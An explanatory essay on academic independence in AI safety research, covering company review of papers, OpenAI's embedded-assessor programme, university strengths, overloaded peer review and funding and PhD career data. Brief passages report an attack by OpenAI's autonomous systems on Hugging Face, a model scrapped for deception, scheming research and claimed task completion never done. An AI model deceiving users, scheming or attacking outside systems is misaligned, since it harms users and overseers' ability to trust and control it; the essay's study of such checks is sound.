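# Academic independence from commercial pressure in AI safety research, and the role of universities

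## What is academic independence, and why does it matter for AI safety?

Academic independence is the ability of university researchers to choose their questions and methods, publish their results and speak about them without a sponsor's permission or fear of losing its support. Universities argued about it over tobacco money long before the issue arose with AI. In AI research, the sponsor often owns the object of study. A scientist who falls out with an AI company can still pay to use its chatbot but usually cannot examine its inner workings, whereas one who fell out with a cigarette maker could still buy the cigarettes and take them apart.

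AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to act on the goals and values people intend), tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), work on misuse, and studies of AI's effects on its users and society. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies now build almost all of these models.

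Commercial pressure is any influence on research that comes from a company's interest in revenue, reputation or lighter regulation. It includes unintended influence, which can be substantial. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, says in CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?* that even companies that never censor a paper can influence which areas get attention. An essay on the research blog Elephant in the Lab describes academics and administrators who fear that sensitive topics could put revenue at risk. That fear can lead them to avoid such topics without being told to.

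### Four freedoms

Academic independence consists of four freedoms: to choose the question, to choose the method, to publish the result, and to speak without risking one's career. A researcher can lose one and keep the others. The best-documented examples in AI safety come from companies and from outside groups working on company premises, because the terms of that work and the disputes have become public. None of these cases happened to a professor, so although they show how each freedom can be lost, they don't show how often that happens in universities.

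Commercial pressure can affect which questions researchers choose to study. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers and blog posts before release. The employee says that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, few were about whether it was right, and review "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is weak evidence, since it is one unnamed person's account of one company. But it is plausible that review discourages some projects without anyone forbidding them. This effect is hard to measure because projects that nobody starts leave no record.

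Choosing a method means deciding what evidence to collect. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outsiders find their blind spots by interviewing staff, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet. Even if that is so, OpenAI still decides part of what evidence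 the assessors can collect.

The written terms matter most for publication, and Transluce, a non-profit lab in the same programme, has made its terms public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which the lab takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment, and keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report before release and may request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Companies have good reasons for such clauses, including security, and Transluce accepted these openly, but they keep the public from seeing findings about the models it has the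 least access to.

The freedom to speak is harder to assess, because it depends on what people expect to happen to them. OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit an attack by its own autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak says OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and has not linked the firings to METR or to the attack. Forlini (2026) reports both accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and no public evidence establishes which is right. The former employees' letter describes remaining staff as "afraid to speak". If that is accurate, staff are less free to speak whatever the real reason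 for the firings, because they act on what they believe happened.

### Quality, neutrality and academic freedom

Academic independence does not guarantee good research, and companies also produce excellent work. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI followed with the first GPT model in 2018. Readers can judge the quality of a company's published research more easily than they can tell which studies it never ran or ran but did not publish.

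Nor does an independent researcher have to be neutral. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called it "outrageous" that technology companies release powerful products without paying for the consequences. In the same interview, in Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023), Véliz argued that independent experts can speak truth to power in a way that people with commercial interests can't. There is no contradiction here. Véliz has strong opinions and, on this account, no AI company paying for them. The institute owes its founding to a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the billionaire behind the investment firm Blackstone, which Véliz values for keeping the work free of ties to AI companies. (Whether a billionaire's money brings pressures of its own is a fair thing to ask.)

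Academic freedom in the legal sense is narrower than academic independence. It consists of the protections that constitutions, statutes and employment contracts give scholars, mostly against the state and their own universities. A company that declines to renew a grant violates none of them, and a tenured professor can have complete academic freedom but no way to examine the relevant AI model. The professional ideal goes further than the law. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) opened a draft report, *Recommended Principles & Practices to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships*, by quoting a demand that the university teacher be "exempt from any pecuniary motive" to hold or express a conclusion. This ideal can conflict with the right of faculty to control their own research agendas, which the AAUP also defends and which a professor could reasonably read as a right to sign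 a contract with an AI company.

### From universities to companies

Companies, non-profits, government institutes and universities all do AI safety research. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It counts 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as safety and reliability work. Government institutes are the newest of the four groups. Their international network began in November 2024 and includes nine countries and the European Union. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).

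The oldest group in the field was a non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Universities followed in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with money from the technology writer James Martin, to study big questions about humanity's future. AI was at first one of its many topics. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the subject famous in 2014.

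A shortage of money and a university's administration can limit researchers' choices, as commercial pressure can, and both did so at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills" and to fit in with the surrounding academic environment. One company, Amlin, supplied about a fifth of the money up to 2016, but it was a reinsurer with no AI to sell. The later trouble came from the university. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on AI risk, gave £13.3 million in 2018, and much of it went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The AI governance team, by then the institute's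 largest, left Oxford in 2021 and became a separate organisation. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough) recounts that the institute closed on 16 April 2024 and blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its parting statement. Sandberg writes as an insider with a grievance, and the faculty would presumably give a different account.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI began in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. The foundation hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of machine learning and make it easier for researchers to move into the subject. Russell's other backers at the time were the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit), the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity) and the Pentagon's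 research agency, none of which sold AI. The new centre was therefore independent of companies, but it relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, which knew of no one else likely to provide substantial money soon.

By then frontier research was already moving from universities to companies. According to the publication Transformer, training a language model less than a decade ago took only a handful of graphics chips, which a university lab could afford, while a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000. Industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academia produced three, according to a Stanford count cited by Times Higher Education. Safety researchers moved to companies too, and for a while they gave up little independence by doing so. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side. From about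 2022, as their products became popular, companies tightened control over what their staff could publish. Researchers also kept moving between institutions. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He later became head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre.

### The case for an independent checker

The argument for wanting someone outside the companies goes roughly like this:

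1. Beliefs about a model's safety affect whether customers buy it and how governments regulate it.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about its safety.
3. The developer therefore has a reason to present that evidence favourably, and the means to do it.
4. So the public needs a checker who gains nothing from either answer.

Recent events support the claim about sales and regulation. In 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. An outside report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own model development prompted calls for new regulation, as NPR notes. The Astra decision also shows that developers do not always judge their own models too favorably, since OpenAI gave up a release over bad results, but outsiders have no good way to tell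 when they do.

AI companies hold evidence that their customers don't see, including the things Transluce had to negotiate for: internal-only models, the raw reasoning that models write out before answering, transcripts from training runs, and safety documentation. One former OpenAI researcher's account suggests that the temptation to be selective with evidence is real. The researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

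The companies accept some of this. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), lists methodological independence among the things that outside assessments may add, "where appropriate". The harder requirement is that the checker gain nothing from finding a system either safe or dangerous. Many safety non-profits depend on donations from people who give because they fear an AI catastrophe, so they have some reason to find danger. The argument is therefore no particular reason to choose non-profits as checkers, or universities if they take the companies' money.

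A checker with no knowledge and no access is useless, however independent. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests this late could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A professor who only sends questions to a public chatbot would have missed the attack and these risks, even with fully independent funding. Knowledge is also hard to gain independently, since many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them at the companies, including METR's founder and several of its researchers.

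I think the reply is right about what a checker needs, but it leaves the original worry standing.

The developer decides who gets access and how much. By early December 2026, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed their four-month pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce's partial remedy is to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so that readers can at least see the gaps. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, none of them a university: Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

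## What can universities do for AI safety that companies and non-profits cannot?

None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors is a university, which raises the question of what AI safety would lose if universities stayed out of it. Most of the people who say it would lose a lot work at universities, including Chesterman and Loy, who both hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they say universities should stop trying to match companies at the frontier and instead judge the quality of research, document where knowledge comes from, and act as a counterweight to private interests.

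Their argument depends on academic authority, by which they mean the recognised standing of universities and scholarly communities to produce and check knowledge independently of political or commercial power. They argue that this standing comes less from credentials than from shared practices, such as peer review and open methods, and that it lasts only while people trust those practices. If they are right, a non-profit could earn the same authority by adopting the practices, and a university could lose it by letting them deteriorate.

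### What universities offer

Open publication is the advantage universities mention most. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by four leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes companies retreating from open research. It reports that Google DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models and has introduced six-month embargoes on papers, and that Meta has drastically cut its fundamental research unit. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist, argues in Stanford HAI's *Three Reasons Why Universities are Crucial for Understanding AI* (2025) that something this important to society has to be studied where researchers can share what they learn. Universities are more open than companies, although companies still share a good deal of safety research. They hardly differ from non-profits, which also publish freely.

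Universities can also wait longer for results. Industry leaders say companies lack the time for long-term AI research, according to Itegbeyogene Patrick Ezekiel on the higher-education site Wonkhe. Ganguli's own project is an example of such research, and no product depends on its results. With backing from the Simons Foundation, 17 principal investigators at 12 universities are studying how training data, a network's architecture and the dynamics of learning combine to produce abilities such as reasoning. If they succeed, developers may be able to control what a model learns by choosing the right data.

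But academics also have deadlines. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post, predicted that universities would take a growing share of the field. One commenter replied that serious AI venues rarely accept a paper unless it shows that something works or explains a phenomenon already observed. Doctoral students need publications, so they will tend to study today's systems rather than the more powerful ones that worry many safety researchers. The commenter admitted having little data for this.

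Tenure protects professors who publish unwelcome results about a model, and employees of companies and non-profits rarely have comparable protection. It does not cover the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the work. It also doesn't stop a government from cutting off a university's grants, and Chesterman and Loy observe that recent American experience has shown research funding can be used to enforce ideological compliance. Tenure also makes it hard to direct what professors work on. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an older forum debate, one participant suspected that a university given money for a chair in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the phrase "AI safety" to its press releases.

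The case for having many disciplines in one place is stronger. A university already employs lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, most of whom don't earn their living from AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a 2026 research agenda on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, addresses which laws an AI system should follow and how to test whether it complies. Computer scientists can't settle the first question, and few lawyers could design the test. A company can also hire lawyers, but they would then depend on the company for their pay. Work that combines disciplines is hard to publish, however. According to the founders of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for alignment research, machine learning conferences often have no room for work beyond conventional computer science, while traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature.

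Many safety questions are about people, such as whether a chatbot misleads its users or makes them dependent on it. Studying these questions may expose volunteers to those harms, so ethical review matters. Universities have standing committees that assess risk and consent before such experiments begin. A non-profit can arrange an outside review, so the universities' advantage is mostly habit and convenience. The committees also do not cover all safety research. Chesterman and Loy say that review structures built around human subjects are struggling to keep pace with tools that generate limitless synthetic data. A university committee would normally have no say over an experiment in which researchers train a model to deceive other models, because the experiment has no human subjects.

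Universities may also benefit from public trust in scientists. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The survey asked about scientists in general, so it is only indirect evidence about universities, and AI safety researchers don't always think of themselves as scientists. For years, universities also did little to make them respectable. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics used to write off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, says they were suspicious of it in the way one is of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students for it.

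### The state of peer review

A regulator who can't follow a technical paper may still rely on the fact that experts reviewed it. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, lists this among the purposes of peer review in explaining its 2027 submission rules. The others are to separate signal from noise, improve the work, and help institutions decide whom to hire and fund. Companies and non-profits also submit papers, but their researchers can skip peer review, whereas academics need publications for their careers.

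Peer review is overloaded. Submissions to the NeurIPS conference grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR received 19,525 for its 2026 conference. Hiemstra (2026) put the number for 2027 at 60,000 and shared a social media post in which Denny Zhou said ICLR had received more submissions than in all its previous years combined. Reviewers are mostly unpaid, and many are graduate students or junior professors. The AAAI conference tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people in a single year to cope with nearly 29,000 papers, according to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026).

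A conference this large has trouble knowing who wrote its reviews, or whether AI wrote them. ICLR (2026) ran two AI-text detectors over more than 75,000 reviews, and it rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications. Halfway through the discussion period, someone released the identities of many authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organisers reset the scores and reassigned the papers to new area chairs, who weigh up the reviews.

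In a 2026 experiment, another large conference, ICML, barred some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help, assigning the policies partly at random. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5 per cent of the barred reviewers who answered a survey had used a language model anyway, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of having a ban than about the effect of AI on reviewing.

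Authors are part of the problem too. An editor at the journal TMLR invited researchers to discuss ten papers they had submitted, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. The journal was about to reject all ten papers without review, so they are not a typical sample. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to act as a reviewer. ICLR has since limited such authors to one paper each and everyone else to 20. The organisers of ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for computational linguistics, are considering limits for the first time in their association's history, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*.

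Peer review still has some value. ICLR accepted only 5,355 of its 2026 submissions, and the organisers found that decisions tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. But a tired graduate student with four papers to review is a weaker check than the public probably imagines. The check is even weaker for papers about closed models, because the reviewer can follow the argument but often can't rerun the experiment.

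### Speed and resources

Critics of academic safety research have two main complaints: it is slow, and it lacks the means to study the systems that matter.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, adds that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. This gives researchers less reason to go through review.

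Gleave points out that training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing and a dedicated team of expensive engineers, and that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Krueger says many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that their work can feel less relevant without access to those models. Stanford's own leaders concede much of this, writing in their essay that universities have too little computing power and data, and the wrong balance of researchers and software engineers, to train people for large-scale model development.

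The complaint that universities are slow is partly out of date, since academics post papers online before review, as other researchers do. The rest of the process is still slow, including hiring and the years it takes to train a doctoral student. How much this matters depends on when one expects very powerful AI. A six-year project would finish too late to help prepare for AI that is two years away, but it should already be under way if that AI takes longer or if people still need to understand these systems after they arrive. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, which is a reason to fund both short and long projects.

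The complaint about resources applies to any study that involves training a frontier model or observing one during training, but much less to theory or research on users. Krueger's observation is also partly about perception, because some company employees report having little more access than academics. The record on interpretability is mixed. In the older forum debate, one participant credited Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic with a disproportionate share of progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Another replied that SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities.

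### Independent non-profits

Researchers who want neither a company's constraints nor a university's pace often join a non-profit, such as Apollo, METR or Redwood Research. They rely on donors partly because American federal agencies have shown little appetite for alignment. New groups are still forming. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that members of the British government's AI Security Institute have joined with Timaeus, a small alignment organisation, to set up a non-profit called Sequent, because they think "alignment is not on track". (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic.)

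These groups are fast partly because they can publish without formal review, either on their own sites or on the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where detailed comments arrive quickly. It also helps that people know each other. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone familiar than to assess a stranger.

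The drawback is that the people who check the work tend to be friends and colleagues of the people who did it. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. In 2023 Krueger listed three reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. One result is wasted effort. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

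A more serious drawback is that researchers in a close community may see what they expect. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own. The paper compares this research with attempts to teach language to apes about 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. It says that most of the papers claiming such behaviour were written by a small, overlapping group of authors who already thought very powerful AI might be near. The critics take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it. Their warning does not show that any particular result is wrong, but it is a reason to have someone outside the group check the results.

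The Alignment journal is meant to provide scrutiny without the delay. Its founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with bonuses for quality and speed. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $1,500 for submitting an excellent review of a 20-page paper within two weeks and writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. They tried a simpler version at a 2025 conference, for about $850 a paper. First reports came promptly, but later replies were slow. The founders also worry that academics will see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. The journal now has managing editors, a senior editorial board and seven advisers. If it works, a non-profit could get much of the review that universities offer.

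### Checking a claim about deception

Suppose a company announces that its new model does not deceive users. What would it take to check?

Before a model can be tested for deception, someone has to define deception. A model that repeats a common mistake has not deceived anyone in the ordinary sense. One that reports finishing a task it never finished comes closer, and one that flatters a user into a bad decision is a hard case. Philosophers, psychologists and consumer lawyers have long studied such distinctions, and universities employ all three. A company that writes its own definition can, even without meaning to, choose one that lets its model pass the test.

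The company has the best evidence for testing its own model, and it can act on a bad result before anyone is harmed. When OpenAI scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour, academics who relied on public releases had no model to test. A non-profit like Apollo can get nearly as much evidence if the company gives it access, and it can finish in time to affect a release. Testers may still over-interpret what they see. As a simple precaution, a university lab with no history in the debate could cheaply score the same transcripts a second time, without knowing which result anyone expected.

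A model can pass all these tests and still leave people believing false things. To measure that, researchers might ask volunteers to use the model for a decision with checkable facts, such as choosing an insurance policy, then compare their beliefs afterwards with those of people who used a search engine. This is ordinary work for a psychology department with an ethics committee. The company has far more conversations to study, but it records only what users typed, not what they went on to believe. The university's disadvantage is that the company may well have replaced the model by the time the study comes out. Readers will then learn more about that type of system than about the one on sale, though researchers should still be able to use the method on the next model.

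The last step is to publish the answer even when it is bad. The company can decline to do so, and a non-profit may have agreed to limits in return for access, as Transluce did with OpenAI. A professor who has studied only the public model has not agreed to such limits, but knows the least about why the model behaves as it does. A convincing check would therefore need all three, with the university group free to report on the company and the non-profit.

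### Which work suits which home

One participant in the older forum debate proposed deciding project by project where research should be done, and the post's author agreed. That seems right, and the deception example suggests how to choose. Work that depends on unreleased models or training records has to be done inside a company or with outsiders it gives access to. Non-profits are better suited to tests that must finish before a release, and to ideas too urgent for a thesis or too strange for a conference. Universities are best placed to work out how networks learn, determine whether a test measures what its name suggests, and run experiments on people. They could also track the same harm across several generations of models, which companies have little reason to do.

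Chesterman and Loy call universities "the obvious hosts" for publicly accountable evaluation of the large models that scientists use. They may be right, but a host also needs the engineers and computing power that Stanford's leaders say universities lack.

Universities ought to specialise in replication, which means repeating someone else's experiment to see whether the result holds. It requires patience and researchers with no stake in the outcome, and much of it can wait until a model is public. But universities have for years judged researchers by counting their papers and citations, so a young academic who spends a year confirming another lab's finding has little to show a hiring committee. This gives the people best placed to do replications good career reasons to avoid them, and Chesterman and Loy want hiring and promotion rules that reward the work.

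## How far do university AI researchers depend on companies for money and jobs?

Academics are less free to publish unfavorable findings about a company's model if the company pays for their laboratory or may hire their students. The available figures suggest that companies pay for a fairly small part of university AI research and matter more as employers than as funders.

### Grants and awards

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) was an early attempt to count how many professors had taken company money. It covered tenure-track research faculty in the computer science departments at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla searched each professor's website and CV for awards or grants from 14 companies they classed as Big Tech, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors for whom they could determine this, 77 (52 per cent) had received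 such funding at some point in their careers.

For another 118 professors, the websites gave too little information to tell. If none of the 118 had ever taken company money, the share for the whole faculty would be 77 out of 267, or 29 per cent. If all of them had, it would be 195, or 73 per cent. The true figure lies between the two if the published CVs were complete, but a professor who left a company award off a CV would count as a "no".

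Abdalla and Abdalla also looked separately at the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. Nineteen had taken company money, 14 had not, and 16 were unknown. The share who had taken company money was therefore 58 per cent of the known cases, but could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent of the whole group, depending on the unknown cases. The table gives the same calculation for AI faculty in general, and for a broader kind of tie that includes company-funded doctoral study, internships, consulting and other past jobs.

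| Group and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty, grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI faculty, grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics authors, grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All faculty, any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI ethics authors, any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

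The ethics authors were no more likely to have company grants than AI faculty in general, so there is no sign here that companies singled out their critics to fund. The companies were funding AI research, and some AI researchers also write about ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla conclude that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", which is a stronger claim than their data support. They didn't record the size or date of the funding, so a small award from 15 years ago counts the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today. They also chose four famous departments, which they acknowledge may not be typical.

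A count of papers gives a much lower figure. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They took funders' names from Scopus, a publications database that collects them mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. They identified 3,136 of the 78,333 names as companies, checking the common ones by hand and matching the rest by computer. They classed any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the count includes companies outside the Big Tech of the title.

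The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit funders supported 51 per cent of the papers, about five times as many as companies did.

These percentages are best read as a lower bound. Authors sometimes leave out a funder, by accident or by choice, and they may not count free access to a model or a cluster of chips as funding. Papers written entirely by a company's own staff may name no funder because the work was paid for through salaries rather than grants. The ten conferences exclude NeurIPS, one of the largest in the field, because Gnewuch and Ruas could not match it in their version of the database.

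The fall after 2020 is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving their work to preprints and their own websites, and perhaps cutting costs during the pandemic. Their data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they don't cover the boom that followed.

The company-funded papers were few but highly cited. Their median number of citations was 86, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no named funder. Companies may pick researchers who are already doing well, so this doesn't show that company money improved the papers. The correlation that Gnewuch and Ruas report between funding type and citations is also weak, at 0.133, which would explain less than 2 per cent of the variation. Their results only partly support the "greater insularity" in their subtitle. Company-funded papers disproportionately cite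 other company-funded papers, but on the same measure papers in the other two groups cite their own group even more disproportionately.

### Why one study found 52 per cent and the other about 10

The two studies are compatible because one counts professors and the other counts papers. If a professor had written 100 papers and thanked Google in ten of them, Abdalla and Abdalla would record one professor with company funding, while Gnewuch and Ruas would record ten company-funded papers out of 100. If every professor were like this one, the first study would report 100 per cent and the second 10 per cent.

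The two studies also handle missing information differently. Abdalla and Abdalla left professors with unknown funding out of their headline percentage, which may have raised or lowered it. Gnewuch and Ruas counted papers that named no funder as unfunded, which can only lower the company share. The four rich North American departments that Abdalla and Abdalla studied are also probably more attractive to corporate donors than the average group that publishes at a conference.

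Neither study measured how much of a laboratory's budget comes from companies, which would be the most useful figure for judging dependence. A professor who gets 5 per cent of the budget from Amazon can risk annoying the company, but one who gets 60 per cent may have to dismiss students if the money stops.

Counts of individual grants also tend to miss money that goes to an institution. The Vector Institute in Toronto gets about a third of its funding from industry, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. They say it has largely stayed quiet about ethical problems its funders have caused, though not necessarily because of the funding. (Mohamed Abdalla himself received money from the Vector Institute and once interned at Google.) In 2026, UCLA's engineering school launched a $125 million semiconductor hub with Meta and four chip-industry companies, according to a student column in the Daily Bruin,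 *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026). A professor who works in such a hub may never have applied to Meta for funding but would still have a reason to care whether Meta stays.

### Where new PhDs go

Companies are a much larger presence in the job market. The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Figures like these come from the Taulbee Survey, an annual questionnaire that the Computing Research Association sends to North American computing departments. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) calls the survey the main source of information on where computing PhDs find work.

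Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* uses a survey of university departments, with response rates ranging from 61 to 83 per cent since 2004. It includes only graduates known to have found work in government, academia or industry, so its percentages are shares of that group rather than of all new AI PhDs.

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has since stopped rising, at least for a while. It was 77 per cent in 2022 and 62.75 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026). Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives 70 per cent for 2023. About 32 per cent went into academia in 2024.

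Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says in its chapter highlights that the share of new AI PhDs going to industry "has stayed flat" since 2022, while the number of new AI PhDs grew by 22 per cent. But the share fell from 77 to 63 per cent, so the highlight presumably means the *number* going to industry. If that number had stayed flat while the total grew by 22 per cent, the share would have fallen by almost exactly that much. On that reading, companies were hiring about as many new AI PhDs as before, and universities took the extra ones.

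The recovery may not last. The Computing Research Association tracks 63 departments that have reported every year since 2020, and its figures cover all computing PhDs, not only those in AI. Industry's share of these departments' PhDs fell from 63.1 per cent in 2022 to 54.8 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 per cent in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1 per cent in 2024 to 33.1 per cent in 2025.

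Among all the American departments that replied in 2025, 935 of the 1,515 new PhDs with known outcomes (61.7 per cent) went to industry. Another 578 had unknown outcomes, so the true share could be from 45 to 72 per cent.

"Industry" also includes many employers with no frontier model to defend. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists through their online professional profiles. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of people with doctorates working in academia three years after graduation fell from about 61 to 47 per cent, while the share at six large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5 to 11 per cent. Most computing PhDs therefore still worked outside those six companies. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were small or did not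 yet exist for most of the period.

### Pay and departures

The best-paid AI researchers earn far more in industry than in universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings for the top 1 per cent in each sector rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to roughly $1.5 million. These figures exclude unexercised stock options and capital gains.

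The $1.5 million gap is between the stars of two different groups, so few professors could gain that much by resigning. Akcigit and colleagues offer a better guide to an ordinary researcher's gain. They compare AI researchers who left academia with similar ones who moved from one university to another, and find that those who left ended up earning 63 per cent more. For scientists in general, the equivalent premium was 23 per cent.

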